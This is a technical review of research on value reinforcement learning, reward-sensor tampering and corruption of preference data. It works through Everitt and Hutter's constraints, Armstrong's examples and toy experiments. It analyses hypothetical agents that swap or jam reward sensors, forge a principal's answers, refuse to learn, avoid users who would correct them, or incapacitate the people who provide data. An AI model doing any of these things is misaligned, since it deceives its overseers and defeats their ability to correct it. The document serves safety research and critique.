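The claim is correct for the neutral move but wrong for losing. No candidate predicts a reward of 0 on a lost board, so a sensor stuck at 0 fails the constraint however B is constructed, if the agent knows the sensor is stuck. With a swapped sensor, the agent expects a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, but the probability under C is 1/3. The expected belief in u₁ also falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the action is not EEP either.

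The mistake matters because losing with a swapped sensor is worth 1/3, not -1/3. If designers permitted this action because it is on Everitt and Hutter's list, the agent would lose on purpose. But the definition of a CP action excludes it, so the agent's choice doesn't change. Among the permitted actions, the neutral move is worth 0 and losing is worth -1/3. The error is in the example and doesn't affect the theorem.

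The three neutral moves have the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer an intact sensor to one stuck at 0. It is already certain that the judge will issue a reward of 0, so a sensor that can show only 0 doesn't change any of the agent's predictions. Similarly, an agent that was certain it had won could fix its sensor at 1 without violating the constraint.

### When the swap passes

With equal priors, the swap is also CP on a lost board. C then gives -1 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each, so exchanging them leaves the distribution unchanged. Every permitted action is worth 0, so whether the agent loses with a swapped sensor depends on how it breaks ties. If it does lose this way, the judge issues -1, the agent observes 1, and its belief in u₂ rises from 1/2 to 1. On both boards, u₂ is the negative of u₁, so the agent has learned the negative of the true utility function through an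 action that satisfies every condition of the theorem.

The theorem remains true in this case. The agent gained nothing from the swap, since before acting it was as likely to be misled in one direction as in the other. But "no incentive to tamper" describes only how the agent ranks its actions, not whether it will tamper or what it will learn if it does.

Armstrong raised the same objection to his own principle about a month after the VRL paper came out. *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* lists several things an AI could do if it learns its values from people's answers and considers two utility functions equally likely. It could build a robot that predicts how people will answer and then rewires them to give the opposite answer. This conserves expected ethics, just as the swap is CP with equal priors. Another robot rewires people at random. The matching fault in VRL would be a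 sensor that ignores the judge and produces rewards at random with the probabilities that C predicts. Such a sensor would pass the CP test whatever the priors, and the agent would treat noise as proof. The 2016 model has no such sensor, because its delusion function always turns the same verdict into the same reward, but a real sensor could have this fault.

In a follow-up post, *Learning desiderata*, Armstrong identified conservation of expected ethics with unbiased learning, in which the agent doesn't push its learning in a direction that suits it. He listed as separate requirements the desire to learn and safe learning, in which the learning process doesn't harm the world. Rewiring people, for example, is unbiased but unsafe.

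Armstrong and colleagues later defined a stronger property to exclude such cases. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone fixes which reward function is right, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. The swap violates this because what the agent learns depends on whether it swapped the rewards. Their grid experiment shows that an agent can do worse without this property even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Each parent was equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and the mother's answer was the correct one. The ordinary learner asked the father because he was closer, although this did not bias the answer towards either career. It valued this plan at 5.2, but by the mother's standard the plan was worth only 2.45. A comparison agent that walked farther to ask the mother could expect 5.0.

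Loosening the CP condition would permit more swaps. The gain formula limits the agent's incentive to tamper, but it doesn't limit the damage tampering does to the agent's beliefs. For example, if the prior of u₁ is 0.505, a swap on a lost board changes each probability by only 0.01 and gains the agent 0.02. A designer who tolerated mismatches of this size would permit the swap, and the agent would learn the inverse of the true utility function as thoroughly as before.

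Everitt and Hutter also ask whether the condition could hold on average over states, which would help the agent that sees a tiny risk in every move. By the gain formula, an agent under this looser condition would still gain nothing from tampering, provided C gives some probability to every reward that B expects. If each reward has the same overall probability under B and C, the overall expected rewards are equal too. But the looser condition permits a swapped sensor that the original condition excludes. Suppose an action leads to either of two boards with equal probability. Let u₁ assign 1 to the first board and -1 to the second, and let u₂ do the opposite. With priors of 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂, an honest sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3 on the first board and 1/3 on the second, or 1/2 overall. A swapped sensor exchanges these two probabilities, but the overall probability is still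 1/2.

### Tampering without an incentive

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out an agent wireheading inadvertently, or someone else altering its sensor. In a note in the conference version, they concede that an agent could delude itself through a CP action, but call inadvertent self-delusion "typically implausible". In the longer version, they explicitly assume that unless the agent deliberately tampers with its sensor, the sensor will be intact and the observed reward will equal the inner reward.

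This assumption justifies using the observed reward in place of the inner reward in the agent's likelihood. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its sensor, and the assumption adds that an agent without this incentive leaves the sensor intact. The agent is right to treat each reward as the exact utility of the state only if the sensor is intact. Without the assumption, the theorem still describes how the agent ranks its actions, but the agent may not learn the true utility function.

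One argument for the assumption is that tampering takes effort, which the agent could spend on something more useful. This is reasonable when tampering means reprogramming a sensor. If that takes any effort at all, the ties in the chess example disappear and the agent leaves its sensor alone. But the agent doesn't value an intact sensor for its own sake, so a small benefit can lead it to tamper. Suppose that the quickest way to move a piece also knocks the sensor into a fault that the constraint permits, and that a quicker move is slightly better under every candidate. The agent would then make the quicker move, not in order to tamper, but because it has no reason to avoid tampering when the move is better.

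Everitt and Hutter also appeal to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which says that modifying a signal can never make it more informative. They expect a CP-VRL agent to prefer being better informed about the true utility function, and so to leave the signal alone. This gives the agent a reason to avoid a sensor stuck at 0, but only if it can use the information in a later decision, and the one-step model has no later decision. Armstrong makes the related point that agents meeting his conditions seek information about their values only to make better decisions.

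The argument fails for the swap. Swapping 1 and -1 destroys no information, since anyone who knew about the swap could recover the judge's verdict. The agent also expects to be as certain after a swapped reward as after an unswapped one, so a preference for certainty gives it no reason to avoid the swap.

Finally, Everitt and Hutter point out that people who work with reinforcement learning assume the agent receives the reward they send. But the 2017 paper on corrupted reward by Everitt and colleagues starts from the observation that sensory errors and software bugs can give agents higher or lower rewards than they should get. Such bugs can occur in many parts of a large training system. The system described in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2* combined data collection, reward model training and reinforcement learning, and a bug in any one component would break the whole system. A misplaced minus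 sign in the code that passes on the reward would have the same effect as the swap, without any agent choosing it.

The constraint helps with accidents only if the agent foresees them. If B includes a fault that changes the reward probabilities for an action, that action is not CP and the agent avoids it. If B does not include the fault, B and C match as far as the agent can tell, so the action counts as CP. The agent then updates on the false reward as if it were exact. Suppose that u₁ is true and a faulty sensor shows 1 after an ordinary loss. The probability of u₁ drops to 0, and no later reward can raise it because Bayes' rule multiplies the previous probability by a factor.

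The theorem also describes an agent that maximises V(a) perfectly, which a trained agent may not do. For example, the best policy for the task in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tampers once or twice in each run and still solves the task, but agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, fail to learn the task.

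## Building the agent's beliefs, and the toy experiment

Designers have to build B and C so that they agree whenever the sensor is intact. In an appendix to the 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter sketch two ways to do this. One starts from B, the agent's predictions of reward, and works out a matching C. The other starts from C and constructs B.

### Trusted states

Many reinforcement learners that plan with a model already have something like B, so only the prior C(u) is missing. The first method Everitt and Hutter suggest is to run or simulate the agent in states where its sensor is certain to be intact. Designers need to identify only a few of these states. In each of these trusted states, B(r | s) must equal C(r | s), the combined prior of the candidate utility functions that assign reward r to state s. Each reward in each trusted state therefore gives one linear equation for the unknown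 priors.

Suppose the chess agent has a third candidate, u₃, which assigns -1 to a lost board, as u₁ does, but 1 to a neutral board. The designer trusts one lost board and one neutral board and reads off the agent's predictions. Leaving out rewards that no candidate predicts, the equations are:

| Trusted state | Reward | Probability under B | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost board | -1 | 2/3 | c₁ + c₃ = 2/3 |
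| Lost board | 1 | 1/3 | c₂ = 1/3 |
| Neutral board | 0 | 5/6 | c₁ + c₂ = 5/6 |
| Neutral board | 1 | 1/6 | c₃ = 1/6 |

The solution is c₁ = 1/2, c₂ = 1/3 and c₃ = 1/6. The lost board alone would have determined only the sum of c₁ and c₃.

In matrix form the system is b = Mc. The vector b lists the probabilities under B, and c lists the unknown priors. An entry of M is 1 if the candidate in that column assigns the reward in that row to the state, and 0 otherwise. Everitt and Hutter solve the system by least squares, which finds the c that brings Mc as close as possible to b:

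c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb.

The inverse does not exist if two candidates agree in every trusted state, because nothing then separates their priors.

Each trusted state gives |R| equations, where |R| is the number of possible rewards, so Everitt and Hutter give |U|/|R| as a lower bound on the number of trusted states for |U| candidates. The true minimum can be higher because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so every state after the first adds at most |R| - 1 new equations. The designer therefore needs at least (|U| - 1)/(|R| - 1) states. With four candidates and two rewards, this bound is three states, while Everitt and Hutter's is two.

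The least-squares formula also does not guarantee that c is a probability distribution. Suppose that on the neutral board B gave a reward of 1 probability 0.9 and a reward of 0 probability 0.1, while its predictions for the lost board stayed the same. The equations still have an exact solution, but it sets c₁ to about -0.23. The predictions for each board are reasonable separately, but no prior over the three candidates could produce both. Everitt and Hutter leave open what designers should do when no prior fits B, and how close an approximate fit has to be.

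A wrongly trusted state does more damage. In the two-candidate example, the designer might trust a lost board on which the sensor swaps 1 and -1. B assigns probability 1/3 to -1 and 2/3 to 1 there, so the equations give u₁ a prior of 1/3 and u₂ a prior of 2/3. Losing with an intact sensor now fails the CP test, but losing with the swapped sensor passes it. The agent then loses on purpose, because losing with the swapped sensor is worth 1/3 and the neutral move is worth 0. The constraint cannot detect the mistake because it compares B with a C that the designer derived from the tampered state.

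Designers could also name trusted actions. Everitt and Hutter mention that a null action, in which the agent does nothing, should be CP. If designers can identify all the states that might follow it, they can use those states in the same equations, provided the sensor is intact in all of them, including unlikely ones.

### A model of the sensor

To start from C, the designer writes down a prior over utility functions, the state probabilities B(s | a), and a model of the sensor, B(r | s, ř). The sensor model gives the probability of observing r in state s when the judge's verdict is ř. The agent then predicts its reward by working out the verdict under each candidate and passing it through the model:

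B(r | s) = Σ C(u) × B(r | s, u(s)), summed over u.

If the model leaves the verdict unchanged wherever the sensor is intact, B and C agree in those states, as the consistency assumption requires. The assumption does not constrain the model in other states, so a model that treated a stuck sensor as intact would also satisfy it. The CP test would then let the agent use the stuck sensor.

Everitt and Hutter consider this construction cleaner but unrealistic, because the designer has to know how each state distorts the reward. They add that an agent with this knowledge could simply maximise its expected inner reward, which would probably solve the wireheading problem.

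Their definitions show how such an agent would work. After observing r in state s, it would update by

P(u | s, r) = C(u) × B(r | s, u(s)) / B(r | s).

This is the repaired likelihood described above for the U-VRL agent, extended to sensors that distort the reward at random. The agent values an action by averaging u(s) over the states, rewards and posteriors that might follow. For a given state, the average over rewards contains the term Σ B(r | s, u(s)), which sums to 1. What remains is

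Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u.

This is the value function of the CP-VRL agent, but here it holds for every action and needs no constraint. If the agent lost at chess while its sensor was swapped and observed 1, it would correctly conclude that u₁ is true. With equal priors, the CP-VRL agent can end up believing the negative of the true utility function, but this agent would still learn the true one.

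The final formula no longer contains the sensor model, so an agent that acts only once can choose well without knowing how its sensor distorts the reward. It needs the model only to learn from the reward afterwards, and will learn less well if designers cannot supply the model.

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a related agent that plans over many steps and holds a single set of beliefs about both the world and the true reward function. They conclude that it has no incentive to plan to corrupt its data to influence what it learns, because a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a chosen direction. They object to the design mainly on practical grounds, because engineers prefer to build systems from separate components and full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation. The agent may also fail to work out which rewards are corrupt.

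### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the constraint in a small simulation and published the code. Rewards are whole numbers from -3 to 3. The simulated world has five inner states, which stand for everything except the sensor. Each can occur with any of four sensors: one intact, one that reverses the sign of the reward, one stuck at 3 and one stuck at -3. These combinations make 20 states, numbered 0 to 19 in groups of four, so states 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 have intact sensors. An agent chooses a state and goes straight there.

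The ten candidate utility functions are two constants, two straight lines, two waves and four sums of a line and a wave, all rounded to the nearest reward. Simpler functions come first in the list, and each function's prior is proportional to 1 divided by its position. The code builds B from this prior and the exact effect of each sensor. The CP-VRL agent has to recover the prior from B, using states 4 and 8 as trusted states.

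Both versions of the lower bound require at least two trusted states here, since 10/7 and 9/6 both round up to 2. Two are enough because Everitt and Hutter chose them well. Four of the ten candidates give a reward of 3 in state 4, so their rewards in that state don't distinguish them, but the same four give 3, 2, 1 and -1 in state 8. The largest error in the recovered prior was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, no more than the computer's rounding error.

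As the theory predicts, the reward maximiser chose state 2, where the sensor is stuck at 3, and valued it at 3, while the CP-VRL agent chose state 4, where the sensor is intact, and valued it at 0.959.

In a longer run, the CP-VRL agent made three choices and updated its beliefs after each. The code sampled a wave as the true utility function. State 4 gave a reward of 1, which only the wave predicted, so the agent became certain of it after one step. It then moved to state 16 and received 2, the wave's highest utility.

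After the first reward, the permitted set contained the five intact states and state 17, where the sensor reverses the sign. The learned utility of state 17 rounds to 0, so reversing its sign changes nothing. Once the agent is certain of the utility function, a distorted sensor passes the test wherever its reading equals the learned utility. For example, if the tenth candidate had been true, one reward would have identified it, and state 14 would have become permitted because the sensor there is stuck at 3 and the state's utility is also 3.

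The code permits a state if the probabilities B and C differ by at most 0.01 for each reward, rather than requiring an exact match. The gain from tampering is largest when B is 0.01 above C for rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and 0.01 below C for rewards of -1, -2 and -3. The agent then gains 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.12, on a scale where the best and worst rewards are 6 apart.

The longer run of the reward maximiser is a poor demonstration of the harm from wireheading. The agent stayed in state 2 and collected a reward of 3 each time, but the true utility function drawn for that run also assigns 3 to state 2, so the tampering did the principal no harm. Averaged over the agent's prior, state 2 is worth about 0.62 and state 4 is worth 0.959, so the CP-VRL agent's choice of state 4 is better in expectation but not in every draw.

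The two figures differ partly because the candidates depend on the number of the whole state, which encodes the sensor's condition. The same inner state can therefore be worth more under one sensor condition than under another. Everitt and Hutter recommend candidates that ignore the sensor, but the simulation does not use them.

The code also mishandles repeated steps. It carries C forward but recomputes B each time from the original prior and the latest reward alone. This makes no difference in the published run, because every reward singles out the same candidate. But if the tenth candidate were true and the agent went to state 14, where the sensor always shows 3, the reward would fit every candidate. B would return to the original prior while C remained certain. All the intact states would then fail the CP test, and only states 7 and 14, both with stuck sensors, would pass. The mistake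 is easy to fix, but it shows that the constraint can steer an agent towards tampered states when B and C no longer agree.

The simulation confirms the algebraic result that the least-squares method and the CP test work when B is correct. It gives no evidence that an agent could acquire such a B. The code builds exact knowledge of what each sensor does into B, and Everitt and Hutter consider it unrealistic to demand this knowledge of a designer. With that knowledge, the agent could have maximised expected inner reward without the trusted states or the constraint. The simulation also generates B from a prior over the same ten candidates that the agent considers, so a matching C is certain to exist. Neither agent plans ahead or learns its behaviour by training.

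### When no action is permitted

In the simulation, every action leads to one known state, so the agent can always find a CP action by choosing a state with an intact sensor. But an agent has no CP action if it believes that every action carries some risk to its sensor. This can happen even if B and C disagree in only one state, such as a lost board with the sensor stuck at 1, as long as B gives that state a positive probability after every action.

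Some of the most general models of an agent have beliefs of this kind. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical reinforcement learner that considers every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI weights these environments by Solomonoff's universal prior, under which an environment's probability falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description. Because no weight is zero, AIXI gives some probability, for any action, to environments in which that action breaks the sensor.

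Experience would not solve the problem, because all past evidence fits the hypothesis that everything continues as before until the next action, which then jams the sensor. The probability of this hypothesis may be tiny, but the CP condition counts every nonzero probability. By 2018 Everitt and Hutter were worried that there might be no policy that passes a later version of their test, though for a different reason, related to how well the agent predicts its own learning.

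The relaxation that Everitt and Hutter suggest, to an average over states, can let a swapped sensor pass because errors in different states cancel. A safer relaxation would measure the mismatch in each state before averaging. Let m(s) be the share of probability that would have to move from some rewards to others to make B and C agree in state s. An action would be permitted if

Σ B(s | a) × m(s) ≤ ε,

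where the sum runs over states. Mismatches cannot cancel here because m(s) is never negative. In the earlier example of the sensor that swaps rewards on two equally likely boards, m(s) is 1/3 on both, so the action fails for any small ε.

If rewards lie between -1 and 1, an agent following this rule could gain at most 2ε by tampering. With ε set to one in a million, the rule would allow a chess move with a one-in-a-million risk of jamming the sensor, and the gain would be at most 0.000002. The rule would need an addition to handle rewards that no candidate predicts, because the posterior is then undefined. It would still permit a swap when the two candidates are almost equally likely.

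### Universal priors for both beliefs

Everitt and Hutter mention a third way to build the beliefs, which is to give the agent a universal prior for B, over computable environments, and another for C, over computable utility functions. They hope the two might be consistent enough for the theorem to hold approximately. This approach would spare designers from having to choose a short list of candidates and hope it contained the true one.

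However, B and C need to agree where the sensor is intact and disagree where it is not. Suppose designers use the same universal prior over functions from states to rewards for both, with each function serving as a hypothesis about the observed reward in B and about the true utility in C. B and C then give every reward the same probability in every state, including states with a stuck sensor, so every action is CP and the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser. Learning would not separate B and C either, because each reward rules out the same functions from both. If the agent discovered that a broken sensor always reads 1, it would also conclude that states with a broken sensor are worth 1.

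The candidates for C therefore have to exclude, or at least make improbable, utility functions that depend on the sensor. Everitt and Hutter warn that a utility function equal to the observed reward fits all evidence, tampered with or not. They propose a broad class of utility functions that depend only slightly on the sensor. The state is a long string of bits, and each function scores every short stretch by the same rule and adds up the scores. If the sensor occupies 100 bits of a million and each stretch is 50 bits long, altering the sensor affects at most 149 of nearly a million scores.

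This works only if the principal cares about all parts of the world roughly equally, as might be true of someone who wants people to be happy wherever they live. Chess does not fit, because the board is also a small part of the world, and a utility function that barely responds to the sensor for that reason would barely respond to the board either. The agent's representation must also place neighbouring parts of the world near each other in the string. Everitt and Hutter present the class as tentative and allow that the class of all computable utility functions might carry no substantial risk.

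Any class this broad needs bounded utilities. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that if an agent's hypotheses include all computable functions and its utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof relies on further assumptions, one of which de Blanc admits may be implausible. The 2016 model avoids undefined expected utilities by requiring any infinite set of rewards to be bounded.

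Later work on AIXI has generalised its utility function but does not supply the prior that VRL needs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows any continuous utility function of the agent's history in place of AIXI's sum of rewards. The function must be continuous because some discontinuous functions have no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t is worth 1 - 1/t, waiting one more step is always better. The agent has universal beliefs about its environment, but its designers choose its one utility function, so it does not learn it. It is a more general utility agent, with a B but no C. The forum post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

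The paper also describes a technical obstacle to matching two universal priors. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions after a finite time, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. The mixture's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Even with an intact sensor, if B's probabilities fell short of 1 in some state, B and C could agree on every reward there only if C's fell short by the same amount.

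Wyeth and Hutter discuss treating the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next. Designers could also rescale the probabilities, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, which introduces a safety laboratory focused on AIXI, lists the same problem among its open questions.

Even with rescaling, the choice of universal prior would matter. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior" under which AIXI strongly believes it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. An agent with this prior may never learn to act optimally. Universal priors are also uncomputable, so an agent could only approximate B and C and could not in general confirm that they were equal. The CP condition would then lose its main practical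 advantage, which is that it is easy to check.

A narrower prior would be easier to check. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies an assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing their utility function. The machine learns from data about the person's preferences, and its prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the value at each point follows a bell curve. With such a prior for C, a mean and a variance would fully describe the predicted utility of each state. If B's predictions were also bell curves, checking consistency would mean comparing these two numbers for each state. The game assumes that both players know the prior's parameters from the start, so designers would still have to choose them.

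## Learning over many steps

An agent that acts over many steps, unlike one that acts only once, can use each piece of evidence about the principal's wishes in its next decision. The evidence also changes the standard by which the agent judges its plans. Everitt and Hutter studied this case in their 2018 report, which shows how the VRL constraint extends to an agent that keeps learning. Some of the report's sentences are unfinished, and they later replaced it with a paper on reward tampering (2019, revised 2021).

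In the 2018 model, the agent takes an action at each step, then receives an observation and some data about what the principal wants, such as the answer to a question. The reward predictor turns the data into an estimate of the true reward function. To choose an action, the agent considers possible futures under different policies and scores each one with the predictor.

### Three ways to score an imagined future

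An imagined future includes data the agent has not yet received, so designers have to decide which data the predictor should use to score that future. Let h be the sequence of actions and observations in the imagined future, D_past the data received so far, and D_future the imagined data. RP(h | D) is the reward the predictor assigns to h after training on D.

A stationary reward function uses only the data that the agent already has:

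RP(h | D_past).

A dynamic reward function adds the imagined data, so it scores the future as the predictor would once that future had happened:

RP(h | D_past, D_future).

A counterfactual reward function uses the data that the agent would have received under a fixed default policy, such as asking the principal a plain question and waiting. The agent cannot be sure what these data would have been, so it averages over the possibilities:

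Σ P(D' | default policy, everything seen so far) × RP(h | D'), summed over D'.

The VRL value V(a) is a dynamic score because it evaluates a state using the beliefs the agent will hold after seeing the reward. Under the constraint, V(a) reduces to a shorter formula, which is a stationary score because it uses the prior.

Armstrong's example of an agent that is unsure whether cake or death is good illustrates the differences. The agent gives each a probability of 1/2 and can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Suppose that it can also ask the principal, without knowing what the answer will be, or forge an answer of "death", and that the predictor accepts any answer as final. The table lists the value of each option.

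| Reward function | Ask honestly | Do not ask | Forge "death" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, agent anticipates its change of goal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stationary, agent ignores its change of goal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Dynamic | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Counterfactual, default policy asks honestly | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under every reward function, an agent that does not ask causes three deaths, which is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. The other columns depend on which beliefs the agent uses to judge what it will do after hearing an answer.

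### The stationary agent and refusal to learn

A stationary reward function gives the agent no reason to feed its predictor false data, because future data do not affect the score. But the reward function changes whenever real data arrive, so a plan that once looked best may no longer do so. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent to someone who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling them because something else always seems more urgent on the day. The problem is milder if each new piece of data changes the reward function only a little.

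An agent that anticipates these changes has a reason to prevent them. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which is worth 1/2 under its present beliefs. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5 under those same beliefs. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it refuses to ask. Armstrong called this the naive version of the problem. He warned that designers can introduce it without noticing if they make the probability that a utility function is correct depend on the agent's evidence and action instead of on the world that results.

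An agent can avoid an answer by not asking, but if the principal sends data unprompted, the agent can avoid them only by interfering, which is more drastic. Everitt and Hutter point out that it could incapacitate the people who provide the data or break its own predictor. They conclude that an agent with a stationary reward function should never anticipate changes to its goal. It should plan as if it will keep following the policy it chooses now, even though it will choose again at the next step.

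Everitt and colleagues illustrate both designs on a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks, but is corrected if the agent passes the user. The agent that anticipates the correction avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores it does not go out of its way to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

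An agent that ignores the change has no reason to resist learning or to seek it. In the cake example, the agent assumes that it will cause three deaths whatever the answer, so it gains nothing by asking and would not ask if that took any effort. The agent also fails to use what it knows. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but whose predictor has not yet received any data about stealing. If the present reward function favours a theft, the agent begins it and stops only when people notice and correct the predictor.

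### The dynamic agent and corrupted data

A dynamic agent may never start the theft, because it expects the correction and scores its plan accordingly. Its goal is also consistent over time, because it always plans to judge the outcome by the predictor's final estimate, even as new data change what it knows. This gives it a reason to learn. If it asks about cake and death, it expects to do the right thing either way, which is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.

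The same reward function gives the agent an incentive to forge the answer. After a forged answer of "death", the predictor assigns probability 1 to death being good, so three deaths have a total value of 3. This is the multi-step version of the chess example, in which the agent loses with its sensor fixed at 1.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish direct and indirect incentives for an agent to corrupt its data. The incentive is direct if the agent prefers a policy because of the data that the policy produces. Any other incentive is indirect. For example, a robot taking the shortest route across a room might cut the cable to its microphone on the way. To isolate the direct incentive, they compare two policies that produce different data but have the same probabilities of actions and observations in every environment and for every true reward function. If the agent values the two policies differently,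 it has a direct incentive.

Their example of a direct incentive uses a simple predictor, a table that lists possible histories with the reward for each. The predictor returns the latest reward listed for a history, or the average of all the rewards in the table if the history isn't listed. The true reward of every history is below 1/2. One policy leaves the data alone, and the other adds an entry at every step that gives the current history a reward of 1.

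The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later γ² times as much. With honest data, the predictor never returns more than 1/2, so the policy is worth at most

1/2 × (1 + γ + γ² + ...) = 1/(2(1 - γ)).

With corrupted data, the predictor returns 1 at every step, so the policy is worth

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 - γ).

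If γ is 0.99, the honest policy is worth at most 50 and the corrupt one 100. (The printed derivation omits γ from the sums, but the totals include it.) Both policies involve the same actions and observations, so the whole difference comes from the false entries. A stationary agent that ignores changes to its goal would value the two policies equally, because it scores both with the current table.

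### The counterfactual agent

A counterfactual reward function keeps the benefits of learning without rewarding forgery. An agent that forges an answer learns nothing about what the principal would have said to an honest question, so it still gives cake and death a probability of 1/2 each. Asking honestly is worth 2 because the agent learns what the principal would have said. The reward function is also the same at every step, which makes the agent consistent over time.

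Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago cannot change what it has to maximise. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. If its task is instead to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched it on, it can still write a message, but the message no longer affects its goal. The comparison agents in their grid experiments were of this last kind. They took the mother's answer as correct, and their default policy was to walk straight to her.

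Everitt and Hutter prove that this design gives the agent no direct incentive to corrupt data. False data could still mislead the agent about its environment, and so about what the default policy would have produced, but a Bayesian agent cannot expect to be misled in a particular direction. The predictor need not be Bayesian, as long as the agent reasons correctly about what would have happened under another policy.

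The design needs more computation, since the agent has to simulate the default policy as well as the policies it is considering. A bigger difficulty is that the default policy limits what the agent can learn. If the default policy never involves asking about cake and death, the counterfactual data contain no answer, and the agent causes three deaths even after the principal has honestly told it that cake is good. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy of seeking knowledge or acting at random, hoping that it would produce enough relevant data. A policy that explores widely could do harm if anyone ran it, but the agent only needs to predict its results.

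The method also does not guarantee that the default policy's data are right. If the default policy consulted someone who was mistaken, the agent would pursue the mistake and have no way to influence it.

### The corruption test

Designers can also keep the dynamic reward function and forbid policies that manipulate it, which is the approach VRL takes with single actions. In the many-step version, C is the predictor's belief about which reward function R is the true one, and B is the agent's belief about what will happen. A policy π passes the corruption test if, for every R,

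C(R | D_past) = Σ B(D_future | π) × C(R | D_past, D_future), summed over D_future.

The left side is the predictor's present belief in R, and the right side is the belief the agent expects the predictor to hold later. This is the EEP condition applied to a policy instead of an action. Since the EEP and CP conditions are equivalent in VRL, it is also the many-step form of the CP constraint.

The test works as intended in the cake example. If the agent asks honestly, its expected later belief in "death" is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, the same as its current belief, so asking passes. Forging raises the belief from 1/2 to 1, so it fails. Among the policies that pass, asking honestly and acting on the answer has the highest value.

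Everitt and Hutter prove that policies that pass a test of this kind give the agent no direct incentive to corrupt data, but their proof needs a stricter condition. The equality must hold separately for each possible sequence h of actions and observations:

C(R | D_past) = Σ B(D_future | h, π) × C(R | D_past, D_future).

The proof resembles the one for VRL. Leaving out the discounting, the value of a policy is

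V(π) = Σ B(h | π) × B(D_future | h, π) × C(R | D_past, D_future) × R(h),

where the sum runs over h, D_future and R. By the stricter condition, the sum over the future data is just C(R | D_past), so

V(π) = Σ B(h | π) × C(R | D_past) × R(h).

The value does not depend on the future data, so two policies that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities have the same value, even if they produce different data.

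This result has a serious drawback, which Everitt and Hutter do not discuss. The last formula is the stationary value, so under the stricter condition the agent gains nothing from learning, which matters here although it did not in the one-step model. Suppose the agent plans to ask and then act on the answer. If it ends up baking a cake, it must have heard "cake". Given that sequence of events, the predictor's later belief in "cake" is 1 instead of 1/2, so the plan fails the stricter condition even though it is honest. A plan to ask and then cause three deaths whatever the answer would pass, because the deaths are no evidence of what the agent heard.

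The looser test lets the agent act on what it learns, but the proof does not cover this test, which can also miss some of the agent's reasons to avoid learning. In Armstrong's example of the reliable source, hearing the statement would pass the looser test even though the agent would rather not hear it. One could instead apply the test one step at a time, so that the agent could act on anything it had already heard, but Everitt and Hutter prove nothing about this version.

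### The integrated Bayesian agent

The test is necessary only because the agent and its predictor have separate beliefs. The integrated Bayesian agent is the 2018 design, mentioned earlier, with a single set of beliefs P about both the world and the true reward function. Every policy it might follow passes the looser test automatically. In Everitt and Hutter's proof that it has no direct incentive to corrupt its data, summing over the future data leaves

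V(π) = Σ P(h, R | π) × R(h), summed over h and R.

This formula, unlike the one under the stricter test, contains the joint probability of what happens and which reward function is right. An agent that asks and acts on the answer bakes a cake when cake is good and causes deaths when death is good. Its actions match the true reward function, so its value is 2 under the formula. If the agent instead forges the answer "death", it knows the answer is forged, so it still gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and its expected value is only 1.5. It therefore prefers to ask.

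The theorem covers a narrower comparison. Both policies must produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities under each possible true reward function, even though one may have much better data to act on. Everitt and Hutter call the setup "somewhat contrived" for this reason. They expect that outside this setup the agent will generally prefer informative data, and that honest data will often, but not always, be more informative.

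Their theorems about the other designs are limited in a similar way. They assume the agent can corrupt the data alongside its ordinary action, without giving anything up and with no other effect. A real agent would have to take some action to forge an answer, such as breaking into a computer, and would then observe different things. The theorems do not rule out that it prefers those actions or observations for their own sake. In particular, false data can favour the actions that produced them, so the corruption can continue even without a direct incentive to corrupt the data.

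### When the agent knows the verdict in advance

The corruption test has a problem when the agent has information that its predictor lacks. In Armstrong's example, the agent already knows the answer will be "cake", but the predictor gives cake a probability of 1/2 until the answer arrives. A dynamic agent without the test therefore prefers not to ask.

The test makes this worse by ruling out asking. Asking would raise the predictor's expected belief in cake from 1/2 to 1, so it fails even though the question and the answer are both honest. Not asking leaves the belief at 1/2 and passes. The agent is therefore permitted to cause three deaths without being permitted to ask whether it should. If the principal will volunteer the answer whatever the agent does, every policy raises the expected belief to 1, so none is permitted.

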